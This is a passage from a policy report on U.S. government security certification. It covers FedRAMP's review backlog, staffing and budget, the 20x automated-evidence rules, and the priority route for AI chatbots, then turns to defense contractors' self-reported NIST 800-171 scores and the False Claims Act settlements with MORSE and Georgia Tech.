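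The published figures also don't quite add up. FedRAMP started with nearly 90 services in the queue, received 69 more packages by July and issued 114 authorizations, which should have left about 45. It reported an average queue of under 15. Vendors may have withdrawn some of the other 30, FedRAMP may have sent some back for repair, or the office may have counted the queue differently at different times. Queue length can therefore be a misleading measure of any certification office's performance, because a package sent back to the vendor leaves the queue without being resolved.

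### Two definitions of the job

The narrower question effectively redefined FedRAMP's purpose. In July 2024, OMB, the White House budget office, wrote in memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, that FedRAMP "must be an expert program" able to analyze and validate vendors' security claims. By 2026, GSA had told ProPublica that agencies were responsible for judging whether a service was safe to use.

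| | M-24-15 (2024) | GSA's later position |
|---|---|---|
| What FedRAMP does with a vendor's claims | Analyzes and validates them | Checks that agencies have enough information about them |
| Who judges the risk | FedRAMP decides whether an authorization is adequate for reuse; each agency still approves its own use | Each agency |
| What a reviewer must be able to catch | A false claim | A missing one |

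M-24-15 was still among the authorities that FedRAMP posted in 2026, so the government changed the job without withdrawing the document that defined it.

The best argument for the expert program comes from the law. The 2022 act that wrote FedRAMP into law requires agencies to presume that the security assessment in an authorized package is adequate for their use, though they can ask for more if they think the package falls short of their needs. In September 2025 the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was pressing them to trust more, telling an industry audience "We need to trust one another", according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). An agency that follows this advice relies on the central review to have caught any problems. If the central office checks only whether the information is there, the presumption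 depends on the sponsoring agency and on an assessor that the vendor paid.

Agencies are not well placed to fill the gap either. Edwards (2026) reported in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* that GAO had urged the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, which bear the risk of the cloud services they use, to fully implement continuous monitoring of those services. People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. Eric Mill, the former GSA official who co-wrote M-24-15, said the public won't accept FedRAMP calling itself "just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong.

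However, agencies do own the risk, and only they know what they will put in the service. The same chatbot might be fine for drafting press releases but unacceptable for sealed court records, and a central office can't settle that for everyone. The attempt to eliminate all risk also made agencies wait a year or two for products that an assessor and a sponsoring agency had already examined. GSA rejects the rubber-stamp charge and says the program has "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms".

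Congress and the White House asked for an expert program but did not fund one, which is another reason for FedRAMP to do the narrower job. Waterman has said that a couple of certifications FedRAMP ran itself under the older requirements cost it $1 million, a tenth of its budget, according to SamSearch's *GSA's New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service Expands Federal Cloud Security Efforts*. If "a couple" means two, 50 such reviews would cost $25 million, two and a half times the program's budget.

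The narrower definition is defensible only if FedRAMP refuses packages that don't give agencies enough information. It did not refuse GCC High, although its reviewers had said in writing that the information was inadequate. Limiting reviewers to checking whether a package is complete adds very little if they can't reject an incomplete one.

### Staff and budget

FedRAMP had a budget of about $24 million in fiscal 2024, including $6 million in temporary pandemic-relief money, according to its public roadmap (FedRAMP, 2025). It started fiscal 2025 with $22 million, but its budget fell to $11 million early in 2025. For fiscal 2026 it had $10 million, almost all of it for salaries and contractors. ProPublica found that this was its lowest budget in a decade. The program was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

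Staffing recovered slightly from its July 2025 low, to 28 people that September. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported a goal of 43 for fiscal 2026 and quoted Waterman's prediction that hiring was "probably going to be one of our biggest problems". In March 2026, ProPublica still counted roughly two dozen employees.

In July 2026 Waterman wrote on LinkedIn that his office needed experienced technologists but that federal hiring was "terribly broken", and he criticized how veterans' preference could block other candidates. GSA put him on leave on July 31 and reinstated him in late August, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026). He was away when FedRAMP opened its first public 20x route on August 3. FedRAMP (2026) said in a July 30 blog post that alumni of the U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship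 for people early in their careers, now made up a significant part of its federal staff. They may be very capable, but a product like GCC High was too difficult even for reviewers who had spent years on it.

Demand kept rising through 2026. FedRAMP received nearly 30 listing forms for 20x in July alone, and by early November nearly 100 products had begun the process, Will reported. Eight had finished it under the full rules, seven of them at the new entry level. The rest are not yet a backlog, because a product can be "in process" while its vendor is still preparing the evidence. But if even half of those vendors submit within a few months of each other, two dozen people will face about as many packages as the whole program finished in fiscal 2024.

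In August FedRAMP also opened temporary paths for vendors on the older route that had lost their sponsor or had got only as far as the old "Ready" designation. When FedRAMP proposed these paths, a law-firm alert, *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026), described them as a way to address "some of the authorization backlog", with packages due by December 16, 2026. So some vendors were still stuck months after FedRAMP announced that the backlog was gone, because without a sponsor they could not enter the queue that FedRAMP was counting.

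### Did faster review lower quality?

M-24-15 directed FedRAMP to measure the quality of each step in the process as well as the time it takes, but the results that GSA and FedRAMP celebrated in 2025 were counts and waiting times.

In a convincing test, engineers with no stake in the result would re-examine systems from two random samples of packages, one approved before December 2024 and one after, without knowing the approval dates. If they found that reviewers had missed a greater number of serious weaknesses in the later group, faster review would be the most likely cause. FedRAMP could more cheaply use the yearly reassessments to count the serious problems that must already have been there when it approved the service, although vendors pay for those reassessments too. It could also publish how often it refused or returned packages before and after the change. Breaches are a poor measure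 over a year or two because they are rare and often come to light late, and because attackers go after the biggest vendors regardless of how well they were reviewed.

No such comparison appears to be public. The closest case is GCC High, which FedRAMP turned away under the old definition and approved 14 months later with much of the same information still missing. That proves the standard changed in at least one case, but GCC High had far more customers depending on it than an ordinary applicant, so its approval is weak evidence about the other 130 services that came through the older process that year.

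FedRAMP now runs one direct check on vendors' behavior. In 2025, its messages about an emergency directive from the government's cybersecurity agency "systematically failed to reach" vendors because of neglected inboxes, according to a notice about a later test (FedRAMP, 2026). Since January 2026 it has required certified vendors to receive and act on such messages, and it sends test messages to check that they do. The test takes little effort to run and is hard to fake, but it only shows whether someone is reading the messages. The 2025 failure can't be blamed on faster review, since most of those vendors got their authorizations when review was still slow.

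The standard of review in those years was not high. GAO found gaps in 2019, and GCC, which FedRAMP had authorized, was broken into in 2023. Much of the old delay was time in line, when nobody was examining anything, so cutting it did not reduce scrutiny. If scrutiny did fall, it was because reviewers stopped asking some questions during the review itself.

Outsiders may soon be able to examine part of this. In July 2026 FedRAMP began showing on its marketplace each product's certification history and whether it is under a corrective action plan. In the same update it stopped publishing how many agencies reuse each authorization, which would show how far a mistaken approval had spread.

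## FedRAMP 20x and automated evidence

Reviewers in the faster reviews of 2025 still relied mostly on a vendor's description of its own system and an assessor's account of how the system had looked during testing. FedRAMP 20x changes the evidence by having the vendor write software that inspects the running service every few days and records whether it meets a list of short requirements called Key Security Indicators.

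When FedRAMP first proposed the indicators, it wrote that earlier attempts at automation had mostly helped vendors produce documents faster, although the 2022 law called for automating the assessments and reviews themselves. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that software could do most of the assessment continuously if FedRAMP stopped asking for a written narrative on every control. That claim covered only "simple cloud-native services", meaning services built from the start to run in the cloud, which excludes GCC High because it is built on decades-old code.

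FedRAMP's current list, *Key Security Indicators* (2026), has 46 indicators, most of them one sentence long. Nearly all refer to controls in NIST 800-53, so vendors are still working to the same underlying standard.

### One indicator, from requirement to repair

The indicator KSI-SVC-ACM concerns configuration, the settings that determine how a computer or service behaves. It calls for vendors to manage those settings with automation and keep them "persistently reviewed for drift". Drift here means that a setting no longer matches what the vendor intended.

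FedRAMP has the vendor build the check. Suppose an AI company stores files that agencies upload to its chatbot. Its engineers write down the intended settings for every storage folder, including one that blocks access from the public internet. A script then retrieves each folder's actual settings from the cloud host and compares the two. If an engineer makes a folder public to fix a problem and forgets to make it private again, the script finds the mismatch on its next run.

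In the first pilot, FedRAMP required a status of True, False or Partial for each check, with supporting evidence, in a form that both people and software could read. The record for the open folder might contain the indicator's name, the time, the folder's address and the word "False". An agency's software could read that record without anyone opening a document.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires vendors to check their machines at least every three days at Class C (formerly moderate) and at least every seven days at Class B (formerly low).

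A False result does not suspend the certification, but the vendor has to treat the open folder as a vulnerability. Under the companion rules, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the vendor decides whether an attacker could probably exploit the weakness and whether internet traffic can reach it, then rates the potential harm to agencies from one to five. If the folder is exploitable and reachable, and could cripple one agency's work, a Class C vendor should at least reduce the danger within four days of finishing that evaluation.

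The vendor also has up to five days to evaluate the problem. So a folder left open just after a check could stay open for 12 days without the vendor missing a target: three until the next check, five for evaluation and four to act. The times for evaluation and repair are recommendations, and they depend heavily on the vendor's own ratings. If the vendor judged the same weakness unlikely to be exploited, it would have 64 days to act instead of four.

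Vendors must report their findings and repairs to agencies every month. If they will not fully deal with a vulnerability within 192 days, they must label it an "accepted vulnerability" and explain why. FedRAMP warns that recklessly or deliberately misrating vulnerabilities will count against a vendor's certification. But it mostly expects carelessness to show up when attackers exploit something the vendor had dismissed, by which time the agency's files may be gone.

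Under the older process, the vendor would have described in its security plan how it controls access to storage. The 3PAO would have read the description and tested the settings during the assessment, perhaps on a sample of folders. Monthly monitoring followed, but FedRAMP says its guidance for that monitoring generally covered only catalogued software flaws. An open folder could therefore have gone unnoticed outside the company until the next yearly assessment. Cutting that delay to a few days is a large improvement, provided the script checks the right folders.

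### Changing a certified service

The vulnerability rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. They also apply to vendors certified under the older process. At Class C, those vendors must check their machines monthly. The rules address the gap between paperwork and practice by treating an out-of-date statement in a vendor's security record as a vulnerability, which the vendor must find and fix like any other. For things that software can't inspect, vendors must confirm every three months that their documentation is still accurate.

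The second rule aimed at drift governs deliberate changes. Agencies used to take months to approve a major change, and FedRAMP concluded that its requirements had pushed vendors to build separate government versions that were worse and more expensive than their commercial products. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused version. In its draft of the new rule, FedRAMP said that an authorization already includes permission to make most changes.

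FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into types, and the vendor decides which type applies.

| Type of change | What the vendor owes agencies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | Installing ordinary software patches |
| Adaptive | Notice within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
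| Transformative | Notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterward | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal customer data |
| Change of certification class | A new assessment | Moving from Class B to Class C |

Vendors must keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request. FedRAMP recommends but does not require a 3PAO review before a transformative change if some of the security decisions need human judgment. It can require advance approval only from a vendor under a corrective action plan or a similar agreement. FedRAMP (2026) maintains that the process still requires "strict change management" and does not allow random changes.

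Treating a new AI model as an adaptive change makes sense if the only concern is where the data goes, because the files stay on the same servers under the same access rules. But the new model may be more likely to follow instructions hidden in a document, which is also a data security problem if the model can read an agency's files and send messages. The agency might not hear about the new model until two weeks after its staff began using it.

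### What the pilots tested

FedRAMP ran the first 20x pilot from April to September 2025. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions, and reviewers finished 13 of them before the phase ended. FedRAMP's *Timeline* lists 12 initial authorizations, while its year-end post lists 13. A government shutdown then stopped FedRAMP from meeting vendors for six weeks, which left many applicants waiting for an answer into the next phase.

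Those first reviews still took human work, even though the evidence was automated. Each vendor had designed its own checks and its own way of presenting them, and FedRAMP found that the submissions ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". Reviewers had to work out what a program was testing before they could rely on its results. FedRAMP has a staff of about two dozen, so this work could create another backlog, although standard file formats should help.

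The second pilot ran from November 18, 2025, to the end of March 2026 and tested the approach at the moderate level. It was open only to vendors that had passed Phase 1, prioritized AI services, and a few kinds of product that FedRAMP considered critical, such as compliance software. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first pilot authorizations on March 6. The official timeline lists eight initial approvals from this phase, with more to follow. By November, Will counted roughly 14 pilot certifications at Class C and 12 at Class B.

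According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, vendors in Phase 2 had to automate the checks for at least 70 percent of the indicators. They could answer the rest with documented processes. Some indicators would be hard to automate meaningfully. One calls for vendors to review and demonstrate "executive support" for their security goals. A program can confirm that an executive signed a policy, but not that the executive will fund it.

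FedRAMP concluded from Phase 1 that the indicators could replace yearly manual assessments "while improving confidence and overall security". The pilots show that vendors can build the checks and that FedRAMP can review them, but the evidence for better security is much weaker. The most important error is a check that returns True for a badly configured system, and neither recap reports how often that happened.

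The participants were also unusually well suited to the task. They volunteered, and the largest group in Phase 1 sold tools for managing risk and compliance. FedRAMP (2025) announced that one of the first four companies approved was Vanta, whose business is automating compliance. The pilots therefore provide little evidence of how a sprawling older product would fare.

### The 2026 rules and the public opening

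FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in late June and said in *Propelling Change* (2026) that 20x was "no longer just a pilot". It expects to support the rules through the end of 2028 (FedRAMP, 2026). The rules become mandatory for vendors on both routes on January 1, 2027, with later dates for some provisions (FedRAMP, *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*).

The rules replace the three old impact levels with four classes:

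- Class A is a new entry level and opened on August 3, 2026. A vendor can apply with a readiness assessment or a SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit of a company's security controls over a period of months. Once it has a federal customer, FedRAMP gives it 12 months to begin moving to a higher class.
- Class B corresponds to the old low level and opened on August 31.
- Class C corresponds to moderate and opened the same day.
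- Class D corresponds to high. FedRAMP planned to pilot it in late 2026 and open it in early 2027.

Vendors on the 20x route do not need an agency sponsor. This removes a step where many used to get stuck, but it also means that no agency official has to examine the product before FedRAMP does. An agency must still authorize its own use of the product.

Class D will be the hardest test, because it covers the most sensitive unclassified data and the services that hold it tend to be large. FedRAMP had hoped to start the pilot by September 2026, but in mid-October it was still asking for comments on the requirements.

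### Who checks the checks

When FedRAMP proposed separate labels for the two routes, it described a 20x service's evidence as "always" accurately reflecting the service's current status. FedRAMP later settled on a single label, but the claim fairly describes the goal of 20x. It holds only for what the checks measure. In the storage example, the script compares each folder with the intended settings, so it will return True even if those settings were unsafe to begin with or the vendor forgot to include an old account full of agency files.

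Microsoft's digital escorts are a good test of automated evidence. One indicator requires vendors to limit each user to the resources that user needs. A program checking this in Microsoft's government cloud would have found a cleared American operator logged in with the right permissions. It could not have detected that an engineer in China was supplying the commands, so the check would probably have passed every three days for years.

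Under 20x, the data-flow problem in GCC High would have been only somewhat harder to hide. Another indicator requires vendors to encrypt information or otherwise secure it, and software can test whether encryption is switched on for every connection and database the vendor has listed. But somebody still has to understand how information moves through the system to know that the list is complete. In the first 20x pilot, FedRAMP classed diagrams as "helpful additional items" that vendors could choose to include.

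The 3PAO is still important, but its job has changed. In the pilots, it verified the results, explained how it had assessed the service, and joined the vendor in technical discussions with FedRAMP. After Phase 1, FedRAMP decided that independent assessment would have to "change entirely", from auditing controls one by one to judging the vendor's security decisions. For example, an assessor now has to check whether a script would detect an open folder, rather than just checking that the folder is closed.

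That takes people who can read code, and the pilots suggest that the profession is not yet ready to do it. FedRAMP found that assessors were unsure how deeply and widely to test. It also said that its own reviews went faster when assessors had reviewed the checking code, which implies that some had not. A simple test would be to create the fault on purpose by opening an empty folder, then see whether the next result is False. This would catch a broken script, but not one that ignores a whole part of the system.

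The vendor still hires and pays the 3PAO, so the assessor still has a reason to be lenient, and that leniency may do more damage under 20x. Under the older process, if a lenient assessor let through a weak control, a different tester might find it the following year. A lenient assessor under 20x can let through a weak check that then produces passing results every three days. Agencies may reasonably trust a hundred passing results more than one, but if the script is wrong, every result contains the same error.

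20x is therefore much better at detecting that a sound setting changed after the assessment than at detecting that a description was incomplete from the start, as Microsoft's was.

### AI services at the front of the line

FedRAMP gave AI services their own priority route in August 2025. GSA (2025) limited it to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. According to the assessment firm Coalfire, a service had to offer business features such as single sign-on, isolate any model trained on an agency's data unless the agency agreed otherwise, and have either interest from at least five major agencies or the endorsement of the federal CIO Council. Vendors also had to be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months.

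FedRAMP held the prioritized vendors to all the initial submission requirements of the first pilot, but it exempted them from the submission deadline, invited them to contact its director, and offered help before they applied. It also promised support after authorization "to encourage adoption". That promise is awkward because an office that promotes a product has something to lose by finding fault with it later, as the Justice Department did with GCC High.

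FedRAMP put ChatGPT on the priority list on September 2, 2025, and its marketplace lists the product as certified from January 9, 2026. ChatGPT now holds a Class C pilot certification, and Google's Gemini for Government holds a Class B pilot certification. Perplexity's full Class C certification lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its enterprise product and its API, which other software can use to call the service. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but Will reported that FedRAMP admitted it lacked the data to show this.

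Each certification applies to a particular version of the service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the federal version searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web, and that only some customers can use the desktop app. Software that calls OpenAI's models must use a separate government address. An employee who opens an ordinary ChatGPT account is outside the certified service, even though it looks much the same. OpenAI plans to add missing features to the federal version through the change notification process, so the certified product will keep growing after its assessment. Agencies will be notified of most additions but will not have to approve them.

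None of the 46 indicators covers a model's outputs or actions, so Perplexity's certification is not evidence that its answers are accurate, although the company stressed accuracy in its announcement.

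## Defense contractors' self-reported scores and the fraud cases

FedRAMP requires an outside assessor to evaluate cloud vendors, but defense contractors have mostly reported their own security scores. Most will continue to do so because the Department of Defense suspended CMMC's third-party phase in July 2026. The main penalty for a false report is a fraud suit, often started by one of the company's own employees.

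### From a promise to a score

Defense contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet NIST SP 800-171. For almost three years after that, a company vouched for its compliance mainly by signing a contract that required it. Since November 30, 2020, contractors have also had to post a score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a Defense Department database. The rule set no minimum score, so a company could post a poor one and still compete, but it was then admitting that it had not met the terms of its existing contracts.

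The score starts at 110, and the company subtracts points for each requirement it has not met. Under the rules in the eCFR, a requirement can be worth one, three or five points, depending on how much damage could result from not meeting it. A guide by Ancitus counts 44 five-point requirements, and failing to meet one of these could let an intruder exploit much of the network or steal CUI. Failing all 44 subtracts 220 points, so a company that met the other 66 requirements would score -110. The lowest possible score is -203.

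Suppose a small parts maker with an ordinary office network fails the ten requirements that contractors fail most often. Henderson and Spence (2022) listed these requirements on behalf of the U.S. Department of Defense's own assessors in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*. The points for each requirement come from the department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020).

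| Requirement not met | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Multifactor login | 5 |
| Federally validated encryption (the firm has no encryption at all) | 5 |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | 5 |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Analyzing logs for suspicious activity | 5 |
| Keeping a record of how each machine should be set up | 5 |
| Assessing risk periodically | 3 |
| Reviewing what the logs record, raising an alert when logging fails, and testing the incident response plan | 3 (1 each) |
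| **Score after these ten gaps: 74** | **36** |
| 14 more five-point requirements | 70 |
| 3 more three-point requirements | 9 |
| 12 more one-point requirements | 12 |
| **Final score: -17** | **127** |

This firm meets 71 of the 110 requirements, nearly two-thirds, but its score is negative. Partial credit exists only for multifactor login and encryption, where a half-finished safeguard loses the company three points instead of five. Every other requirement is scored as either met or not met, and in a self-assessment the company decides which. If it counts four half-finished five-point safeguards as met, it gains 20 points.

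### What outside checks found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) tested some of these judgments at ten contractors that did military research, all of which had assessed themselves. The audit's project manager described them to Federal News Network as a mix of universities, nonprofit institutes and companies. The auditors visited by video because of the pandemic. They used screen sharing to see how the contractors had set up their systems, and tested a selection of controls they considered critical.

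The auditors found weaknesses at all ten contractors. Five had no automated controls on USB drives and other removable media, four did not enforce multifactor login or strong passwords, and four left unused accounts open. Three were slow to find or fix vulnerabilities. Five contractors had given themselves scores above a level redacted in the public version of the audit, and the auditors found problems at all five. The auditors concluded that relying on a self-assessment "is not an effective method for determining compliance".

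Many of the contractors' explanations sound more like poor judgment than lying. One administrator turned off his firewall's logs and alerts because the project had few users and he trusted them. Another contractor thought its guarded building made up for unencrypted computers.

The auditors' judgments were also open to dispute. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversaw some of the contracts, objected that SP 800-171 does not require technical controls on removable media if a company protects the media in other ways. Removable media was the only weakness reported at two of the ten contractors. The command also disputed a finding about physical security, and physical security was the only weakness reported at a third contractor. If the Navy was right on both points, seven of the ten fell short instead of all ten. That is still a poor result, but a contractor's score could have depended on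 which government office reviewed it.

If the ten contractors had been a random sample, ten failures out of ten would suggest that at least three-quarters of such contractors had some weakness. But all ten did research, so the results are weaker evidence about machine shops or large weapons makers. The audit also can't show how much the typical score was inflated, because the auditors did not test all 110 requirements and the scores are not public. An earlier inspector general audit, summarized in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Vulnerable Systems*, found similar lapses but covered only nine contractors.

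A better measure would compare each contractor's reported score with the one government assessors gave it. The department must have such pairs of scores, because its assessors score companies that have already scored themselves, but it has published very little about these pairs. Henderson and Spence's slides include a chart of average original and updated scores, with no text explaining how many companies it covers or how the assessors chose them.

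MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government and helped write SP 800-171, told the department that self-assessments "have proved to be unreliable". Citing recent government assessments, but not their pass rates, it expected very few contractors to pass an outside assessment on the first attempt. MITRE attributed failures partly to SP 800-171A, the companion document assessors use, which breaks the requirements into about three times as many items and puts heavy weight on written procedures. A company may honestly score a working safeguard as met, then lose the points in an outside assessment because the company never wrote down who maintains it.

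Contractors have become less sure of their scores. In a survey of 302 defense contractors reported by MeriTalk (2026), the average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier, but only 65 percent of those that had submitted a score were very or extremely confident in it, down from 89 percent. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) notes that 2025 was the first year the survey's average was above zero. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, paid for the survey and benefits if contractors are worried. Still, an average of 51 means many companies report falling well short of a standard that has bound them since 2017. Inflated scores are only part of the problem, because the department also kept buying from companies that had admitted their gaps.

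### Suing over a false score

A company is liable under the False Claims Act only if it acted knowingly, which includes recklessness and deliberate ignorance but not an honest mistake. An invoice can count as false if the company hides that it has broken an important condition of the contract. The government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties.

The act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf, which is called a qui tam suit. A whistleblower files the case under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

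That $6.8 billion is the latest yearly total and a record. TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that it counts judgments still on appeal, including one for $1.6 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, also a record. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the total, while nine cybersecurity settlements brought in about $52 million, less than one percent. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that recoveries in cybersecurity cases more than tripled in each of the past two years.

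### MORSE: a reported 104 and a measured -142

MORSECORP (MORSE) is a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts. Its case is the best-documented one of a false score because the company accepted responsibility for a detailed list of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025).

On January 21, 2021, MORSE reported a score of 104. That is six points below the maximum, which allows at most six unmet requirements. MORSE admitted that until that day it had not had a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. It had also used an outside email host since 2018 without ensuring that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level.

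A consultant that MORSE hired in 2022 to look for gaps put its score at -142 that July and reported that the company had implemented about 22 percent of the controls. That leaves roughly 86 requirements unmet or only partly met. Most of these gaps probably existed when MORSE reported its own score 18 months earlier, because a company would notice losing 80 safeguards in that time, and MORSE admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time since January 2018. Some of the difference could still have arisen between the two assessments.

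MORSE left the 104 in the database. Kevin Berich filed a qui tam suit in January 2023, and the government served a subpoena seven weeks later. Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies Berich as the company's head of security. In June 2023 MORSE replaced the score with a 57 from an outside assessor, followed by an 82 in October and a perfect 110 in May 2024.

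The false score stood for nearly 29 months, including almost 11 after MORSE received the consultant's result. The company agreed to pay $4.6 million, and Berich's share was $851,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. MORSE reached a full score 14 months after the subpoena, so it was able to meet the requirements once ignoring them became expensive.

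### Georgia Tech: a score for no particular system

The Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles research contracts for the university, reported a score of 98 in December 2020. The score supposedly covered the whole campus, but the government alleged that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system and had based the score on a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that did not process defense information for any contract.

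The case concerned the Astrolavos Lab, which did sensitive cyber-defense research for the military. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the lab had no security plan until at least February 2020 and did not run antivirus software on its computers and networks until December 2021. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, brought the suit in July 2022, and the government joined it 19 months later.

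Unlike MORSE, Georgia Tech admitted nothing. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* of September 2025, the university's research corporation "strictly denies" the allegations, and no court ruled on them. It had earlier argued that the security rules did not apply to its contracts, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Tech settles cybersecurity whistleblower suit for $875k*. The two contracts were worth about $31.2 million, and triple damages could have exceeded $90 million. The $875,000 settlement was less than three percent of the contracts' value, and the two whistleblowers received $201,250 of it. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) described the sum as small compared with what observers had expected. A low settlement can mean the government doubted its case, and Georgia Tech's argument about the contracts might have succeeded in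 court.

No corrected score for the lab is public, so nobody can say how inaccurate the 98 was. If the government was right, the score described no actual network, so there was no correct score to compare it with. An outside assessor would have had to start by asking which computers the score covered.

### When the assessor is the one deceived

Outside assessors can miss problems that a company hides from them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of Danielle Hillmer, a former product manager at Accenture Federal Services. From March 2020 to November 2021, she allegedly misled the government about the security of a cloud platform, according to Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025). WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026)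 lists the Army, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs among the platform's customers.

Prosecutors say she claimed the platform had access controls, logging and monitoring that it lacked. They also say a colleague and an outside firm repeatedly warned her that it did not meet FedRAMP's requirements. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon cloud fraud former federal contractor manager hit with DOJ indictment* (2025) reports that she allegedly hid deficiencies from the third-party assessors during their 2020 and 2021 audits and told others to hide them too. She pleaded not guilty, and there has been no public sign of a trial or verdict.

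If the allegations are true, the assessors saw staged evidence and were not going easy on a client. They would have seen the same evidence if the government had paid them, so this was a different failure from assessor capture. It might have worked better to have assessors choose what to test and log in to see it, and to give the colleague who objected a protected way to reach them. Accenture seems to have reported the matter itself. SecurityWeek links the charges to a voluntary disclosure that the company described in a 2023 securities filing. The Justice Department offers reduced penalties to companies that report themselves, which gives management a reason to disclose a problem once it learns of one.

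### How much liability can do

Brenna Jenny, who oversees False Claims Act enforcement, said in January 2026 that cybersecurity cases are "not about data breaches" and are "premised on misrepresentations", according to Akin's *Top DOJ False Claims Act official confirms significant upward trajectory*. The government therefore doesn't have to wait for a theft or prove that one happened. Neither the MORSE nor the Georgia Tech settlement alleges that anyone stole data. This is the act's greatest strength as a check on certification, because a buyer may never find out that an intruder has copied its files.

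But liability comes late. MORSE settled more than four years after reporting its false score, and Georgia Tech almost five years after reporting its own. The department relied on MORSE's false score of 104 for more than two years. If a foreign intelligence service took information from the network during that time, the $4.6 million settlement can't recover it.

It also depends on insiders. Hogan Lovells describes whistleblower suits as the primary basis for cybersecurity settlements. Berich, Craig and Koza all worked in security and could recognize a false score. A 20-person machine shop may have nobody with that expertise, or the only person who understands the network may be the one who filled in the score. The companies that are least likely to produce a whistleblower are therefore the ones that have the most trouble assessing themselves accurately.

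The courts could weaken this check. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that the whistleblower provisions were unconstitutional. An appeals court threw out that ruling on September 1, 2026, but sent the case back for the judge to consider two other constitutional arguments, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two more appeals courts. If one of these challenges succeeds, the Justice Department could still sue, but it would have to find the cases itself.

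The odds of being caught are also low. There were nine settlements in fiscal 2025, in a supply base of about 200,000 companies, though only some of those hold CUI. A contractor that put its chance of being caught at one in a hundred would face an expected cost of $46,000 from a settlement the size of MORSE's, which is almost certainly less than the price of installing 86 missing safeguards. Companies may still fear a lawsuit more than this calculation implies, especially when one named person has to sign. MITRE warned that the executive who affirms compliance under CMMC would be "a likely target" of suits. It also said that getting such a signature can take weeks in a large organization, and some of that time is presumably spent asking whether the statement is true.

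Liability can even discourage a company from checking its own security. The strongest evidence against MORSE was a report it had commissioned from a consultant. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first to rest on a contractor's failure to promptly update its score after a lower outside result. A cautious executive could conclude that an outside review is dangerous unless the company is ready to act on it. The False Claims Act weakens this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is harder to prove than knowledge documented in a consultant's letter reporting a score of -142. A certification scheme could reduce the problem by protecting companies that correct a score promptly after finding an error.

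Finally, a statement has to be precise before anyone can prove it false. Someone else could recalculate MORSE's score from a published list. The dispute over removable media would be harder to prosecute, since a contractor that sided with the Navy could hardly have been lying. Similarly, a developer that certifies its AI model as "safe" has said very little that a court could call false. If it certifies that a named version refused 98 percent of the requests in a named test, an outsider can repeat the test, and an employee who saw a different result has something definite to report.

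## The supply of CMMC assessors

CMMC's third-party phase was supposed to replace contractors' own scores with the findings of outside assessors. In 2020 this profession did not exist. By December 2025 there were 92 authorized C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO, and tens of thousands of contractors were expected to need assessments.

### How firms and people qualify

The Cyber AB decides which firms may conduct CMMC assessments. The Department of Defense does not pay it under their contract, and it collects fees from the firms it authorizes. It therefore depends to some extent on the firms it oversees for income, as a C3PAO does on its clients.

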